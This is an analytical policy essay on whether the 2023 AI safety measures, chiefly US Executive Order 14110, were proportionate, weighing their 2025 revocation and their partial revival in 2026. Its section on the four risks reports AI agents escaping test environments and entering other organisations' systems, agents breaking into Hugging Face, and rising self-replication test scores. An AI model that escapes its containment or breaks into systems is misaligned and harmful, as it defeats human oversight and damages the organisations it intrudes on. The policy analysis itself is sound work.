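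The case for acting was based on the trend in AI capabilities and on expert opinion. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5, and nobody knew what the next models would be able to do. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent. A larger survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023 found the same median. Such forecasts are mostly guesswork, but a government can give them little weight and still think a precaution is worth taking if it imposes little burden.

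Most of the safety measures were cheap. The reporting duty applied to a handful of companies, and the US institute started with $10 million. Both were mainly ways to get information, which is most valuable when nobody knows how large a risk is. *Incomplete assessments*, a paper on Covid-19 policy, notes that judging a policy fairly requires comparing it with a broad range of alternatives. The obvious alternative in October 2023 was to wait for clearer evidence. Waiting would have saved little money, and the government would have started hiring testers later.

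The reporting and testing measures were therefore proportionate, given the evidence at the time. Biden may still have been wrong to combine them with instructions on workers, civil rights and competition, and critics have a better case against the order's breadth than against its safety provisions.

### Panic, good timing or poor instruments

Commentators have drawn three main conclusions from the reversal. Many were writing about Trump's own order of June 2026 or the draft he rejected in May, but their arguments also apply to the 2023 policies.

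Some think Washington panicked and Trump corrected the mistake. The R Street Institute's *Trump's New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden's Bureaucratic Mess*, written in the week of the revocation, said he had "rightly hit the reset button" and steered the country back towards a more prudent policy. The Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026), an opinion article on the May draft, describes a reflex in which anxiety about a new technology leads to a task force, then a process, then an expectation that innovators will wait for the government's approval, though it concedes that AI will create real risks. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, said even the milder order Trump signed in June rested on "a dangerous confusion".

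People who hold this view can consistently support some action in 2026, because they may think Claude Mythos Preview justified an executive order and GPT-4 did not. But the complaint about government approval does not fit Biden's order well, because the order never required developers to get approval. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report, describes the 2023 order as a light-touch approach that fell well short of what many experts had called for. If those experts were right, the order was an under-reaction.

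Others think the response was right but early. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* comes closest to this position, arguing that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond for national security reasons, even if their leaders oppose regulation. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), saw a wider pattern of the administration scrapping something, realising that it was necessary and rebuilding a sloppier version. By late June, some people in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

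The industry's nostalgia for Biden's rules is weak evidence that they were good for the public, because companies may just have preferred them to sudden export controls. The timing of the rules is better evidence. The first known training run above Biden's threshold very probably crossed it shortly before Trump revoked the order. The reporting duty therefore came about a year early, which is not long to set up the forms, staff and secure systems it required.

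Starting early also gave agencies time to learn. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who said that agencies used to depend on companies to explain their models, but now felt "prepared enough" to test a model themselves. They could hardly have learned this in the few weeks between the announcement of Mythos and the first draft of Trump's order.

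A third group supports the aims but not the instruments. It includes Sara Hooker, who criticized fixed compute thresholds, Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts rapid AI progress. According to thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Ball and Kokotajlo thought the arrangement in the May draft was probably worse than nothing. But Ball also argued that developing frontier models is clearly interstate commerce and that Congress should pass a federal law to regulate it.

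*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight but Stopped at the Trailhead* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) similarly complains that the signed order set up some of what a mandatory system would need but ruled one out in the same section.

This third position fits the history of Order 14110 best. Biden wanted the government to know more about advanced models before their release, and Trump, who had campaigned against the order, ended up wanting much the same. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but whether it was a poor instrument depends on what else was available. Republicans controlled the House, so Biden's realistic alternative may have been no federal measure at all.

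### Why survival is weak evidence of merit

Governments and companies kept some of the 2023 measures and dropped others, and both groups include plausible examples of sound and unsound measures.

| | Kept | Not kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The International AI Safety Report | The duty to report large training runs |
| **Not sound** | The promises in the Bletchley Declaration, which a government can keep by doing almost nothing | Anthropic's three-month interval between evaluations, which the company said had led to rushed tests |

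Readers may disagree about which row a measure belongs in. But a weak measure can easily outlast a good one, because hardly anyone opposes a measure that requires nothing of them.

Repeal does not prove public anger either. *Reactions to policy action*, a paper on climate policy, distinguishes repeal from backlash, an abrupt hostile reaction in which the general public plays a central part. A policy can be repealed without a backlash, and it can also survive one. Before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, there was no mass protest against its requirement to report training runs.

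The revocation of Order 14110 is only weak evidence that the order was an over-reaction, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose someone thought in 2024 that the order was equally likely to be an over-reaction or a sound measure. Suppose also that Trump would revoke an over-reaction with 90 percent probability and a sound order with 75 percent probability, the second figure being high because he had promised to revoke it. Out of 100 orders of each kind, he would revoke 90 over-reactions and 75 sound orders, so over-reactions would make up 90 of the 165 revoked orders, or about 55 percent. News of the revocation should therefore raise this person's estimate that the order was an over-reaction only from 50 to about 55 percent.

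If Trump had kept the order, that would have been stronger evidence. He would have kept 10 over-reactions and 25 sound orders, so the chance that this one was an over-reaction would have fallen to 29 percent. Survival under a friendly government is much weaker evidence. If such a government keeps 90 percent of sound measures and 85 percent of unsound ones, someone who was 50 percent confident that a measure was sound should become only 51 percent confident after it survives.

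The same calculation can include the partial revival in 2026. Suppose a government later brings back the function of 40 percent of the sound orders it revoked, but of only 15 percent of the over-reactions. That makes 30 sound orders and 13.5 over-reactions, so the chance that a revived order had been an over-reaction is 31 percent. This result depends heavily on the 40 and 15 percent figures, which are guesses. If Mythos would have led to a new order whether or not Biden's had been sound, the revival is not evidence either way.

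### The four risks of 2023, three years later

Evidence about the risks is a better guide to calibration than what later happened to the measures. In 2023, governments and companies paid most attention to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and synthetic media.

Biden took biology especially seriously and set a much lower compute threshold for it. Research since then suggests that models help people much more with planning than with laboratory work. The evidence includes Anthropic's trial with Opus 4 and the UK institute's December 2025 report that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus from its genetic material.

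The best test of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site asked 153 novices to carry out tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5 percent) and five in the internet group (7 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6.

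So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and there is no known comparable trial with 2026 models. The trial is reassuring about the models of that time, but it does not show that officials were wrong to prepare in 2023. Screening DNA purchases makes particular sense while the uncertainty lasts, because it can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

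AI models' cyber skills have improved quickly. In the UK institute's tests, the best models completed about 10 percent of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025. In the 32-step simulated attack that the institutes later used for Kimi K3, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. Mythos Preview, which had a larger computing budget, averaged 22 steps in April 2026. It was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts.

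The simulated network had no defenders, but there have also been real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

If officials in 2023 misjudged the cyber risk, they underestimated it. None of the main measures gave hospitals, banks or power companies early access to a powerful model so that they could repair their systems before attackers got a similar one. The trusted-partner scheme of 2026 is an attempt to do this.

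Loss of control seemed much more speculative in 2023 than it does now. The UK institute has since tested models on simplified versions of the skills they would need to copy themselves without permission. Success rates rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, although the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. In 2026, agents from several developers left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. These incidents make the 2023 concern much more credible, but they do not show that its most extreme version was right, because people discovered the agents and could still stop them.

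The evidence on synthetic media is mixed. Much of the early concern was about elections, and the main remedy was to mark AI-generated content. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 viral AI-generated items connected with the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and no evidence that they had affected the results. Sexual imagery has been a worse problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

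Biden's order mentioned abuse images, but only as one item in its instructions on synthetic content. Watermarks do little to prevent the harm these images cause, because the harm does not depend on anyone believing the images are real. Congress chose a more suitable remedy in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

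| Risk | The concern of 2023 in hindsight | US federal policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Still uncertain | Voluntary tests by the US institute; outside the scope of Order 14409 |
| Cyberattacks | Justified, perhaps understated | Voluntary access for the government under Order 14409 |
| Loss of control | Partly justified | Voluntary practices for developers and the White House Accord |
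| Synthetic media | Justified, but not mainly for elections | Criminal law on intimate images; content marking no longer a priority |

US policy only partly matches this evidence. The evidence is clearest for cyberattacks, which have also received the most new attention. But Trump left biological weapons out of his order on testing, even though an engineered pandemic could do far more damage than a typical cyberattack and the evidence does not rule out that models make such a pandemic more likely.

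### Did officials follow capability or publicity?

In *Disproportionate policy response*, Maor summarises research suggesting that policymakers react disproportionately because they distribute their attention inefficiently. If that happened here, policy should have followed famous model releases more closely than model capabilities.

The events of 2022 and 2023 support this in part. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from a series that had finished training in early 2022, and programmers could already pay to use similar models. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 let anyone try one for free. But GPT-4 was a real advance in capability, so officials in 2023 were responding to both wider access and more capable models.

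Over the next two years, safety policy weakened as models became more capable. Their success rate on the UK institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose about fivefold, while Trump revoked Order 14110 and the summit hosts put safety aside. No release in that period frightened the public about safety as ChatGPT and GPT-4 had. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 caused great alarm in January 2025, but mainly about competition.

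Mythos brought attention back to AI safety. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that the model's release partly inspired the draft order of May 2026, and that Anthropic itself had called it too dangerous for the public. The UK institute's tests confirmed that Mythos was more capable. But the White House acted only after a company's dramatic announcement, although the US government's own institute had been testing models since 2024.

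Trump's officials could make the same mistake in applying the new order. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, David Sacks wrote that they had intended it only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for incremental versions. But if each version of a model is 10 percent better than the last, the eighth is almost twice as good as the first, even though none of them is a step change. A fixed score on the classified test would catch this gradual progress, while a rule that compares each model only with its predecessor would not.

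Meyer suggests that over-reaction and under-reaction share three causes: learning the wrong lessons from earlier incidents, dividing decisions among offices that each focus on one kind of threat, and having strong preferences beforehand. Strong preferences were clearly a factor in the Trump administration. The former official who spoke to CyberScoop said that its early rhetoric against guardrails had left it without a good word for the tests it now wanted. The division among offices may help explain why an order designed largely around cybersecurity agencies left out biology.

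Politicians may also respond disproportionately on purpose. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that they sometimes under-react to avoid blame, and that this can lead to a deliberate over-reaction later. The US government went sixteen months without a presidential order on testing. Within weeks of adopting one, it used export controls that took two products off the market. This fits Maor's pattern, but nobody has shown that fear of blame was the motive, and what officials knew about the models may have justified the controls.

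Technical staff tracked what AI models could do more steadily than political leaders did. The British and American institutes kept testing models between scares, and the thresholds in European and Californian law apply whether or not a model gets press coverage.

### Designing measures for the next surprise

A legislature could attach a review date to any measure it adopts in a hurry, much as Roberta Romano proposed for financial laws. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) recommends that governments treat each AI policy as a hypothesis to test and revise, because companies adapt to rules in ways that nobody can fully predict. The argument is theoretical, and Paz does not show that regularly revised policies work better.

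Expiry dates help a law's opponents, who only have to block renewal to end it. If Congress must renew a law every two years and has an 80 percent chance of doing so each time, the law has about a one-in-three chance of surviving five votes. Legislators can avoid this by requiring a review but keeping the law in force unless they vote to change it, though they may then ignore the review.

Capability triggers tie the rules to what models can do, so someone has to design tests, stop developers from training for them and replace them as models improve. Paz warns that companies may also design products to stay just outside a regulated category. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that its outside assessors would add time and expense, but thinks this is manageable because the research centres it has in mind already have secure facilities and expert staff.

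A compute threshold and a capability trigger work better together than either does alone. Before anyone knows what a model can do, the threshold can identify whether its developer must test it, and the trigger can then determine which safeguards it needs. Small models with dangerous skills would still not be covered unless officials could add them individually, as the European Commission can.

Voluntary testing puts careful companies at a disadvantage, even with a good trigger. Lawfare noted that a developer taking part in the 90-day review in Trump's May draft would release its model later than one that refused. Sacks called the reduction to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying a release. A statute would instead solve the problem by applying to every developer, and a president could not revoke it. In June 2026 Lori Trahan complained that no federal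 law governed how companies build and test the most powerful systems, and that no agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong.

Passing a statute takes time and usually requires concessions, such as overriding state laws that some of its supporters value. Drafting the text in advance would save some time. Stix and Maas proposed in 2021 that people with different worries about AI should reach "incompletely theorized agreements", a legal term for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about human extinction could both support outside testing and incident reports.

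Such agreements can break down when money is short. An institute that can afford only one more team has to decide which danger matters more, and both the British and the American institutes put national security first. Texts drafted in advance can also become outdated, as the White House commitments on hacking did within three years.

A more general objection to making rules durable is that mistakes become durable too. A mistake in a law is much harder to correct than one in an executive order. Stix and Maas warned that early ways of framing a problem can limit later choices. California and New York have written Biden's compute threshold into law, and until it is changed it will exempt smaller models, even if some of them become dangerous.

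Legislators can reduce this risk by putting the basic duties in a statute and letting an agency adjust the thresholds and tests. But an agency that can tighten the rules can usually loosen them too, perhaps under pressure from the White House. A statute could allow changes in only one direction, but legislators would have to choose the right one. Obernolte and Trahan arguably chose the wrong one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it.
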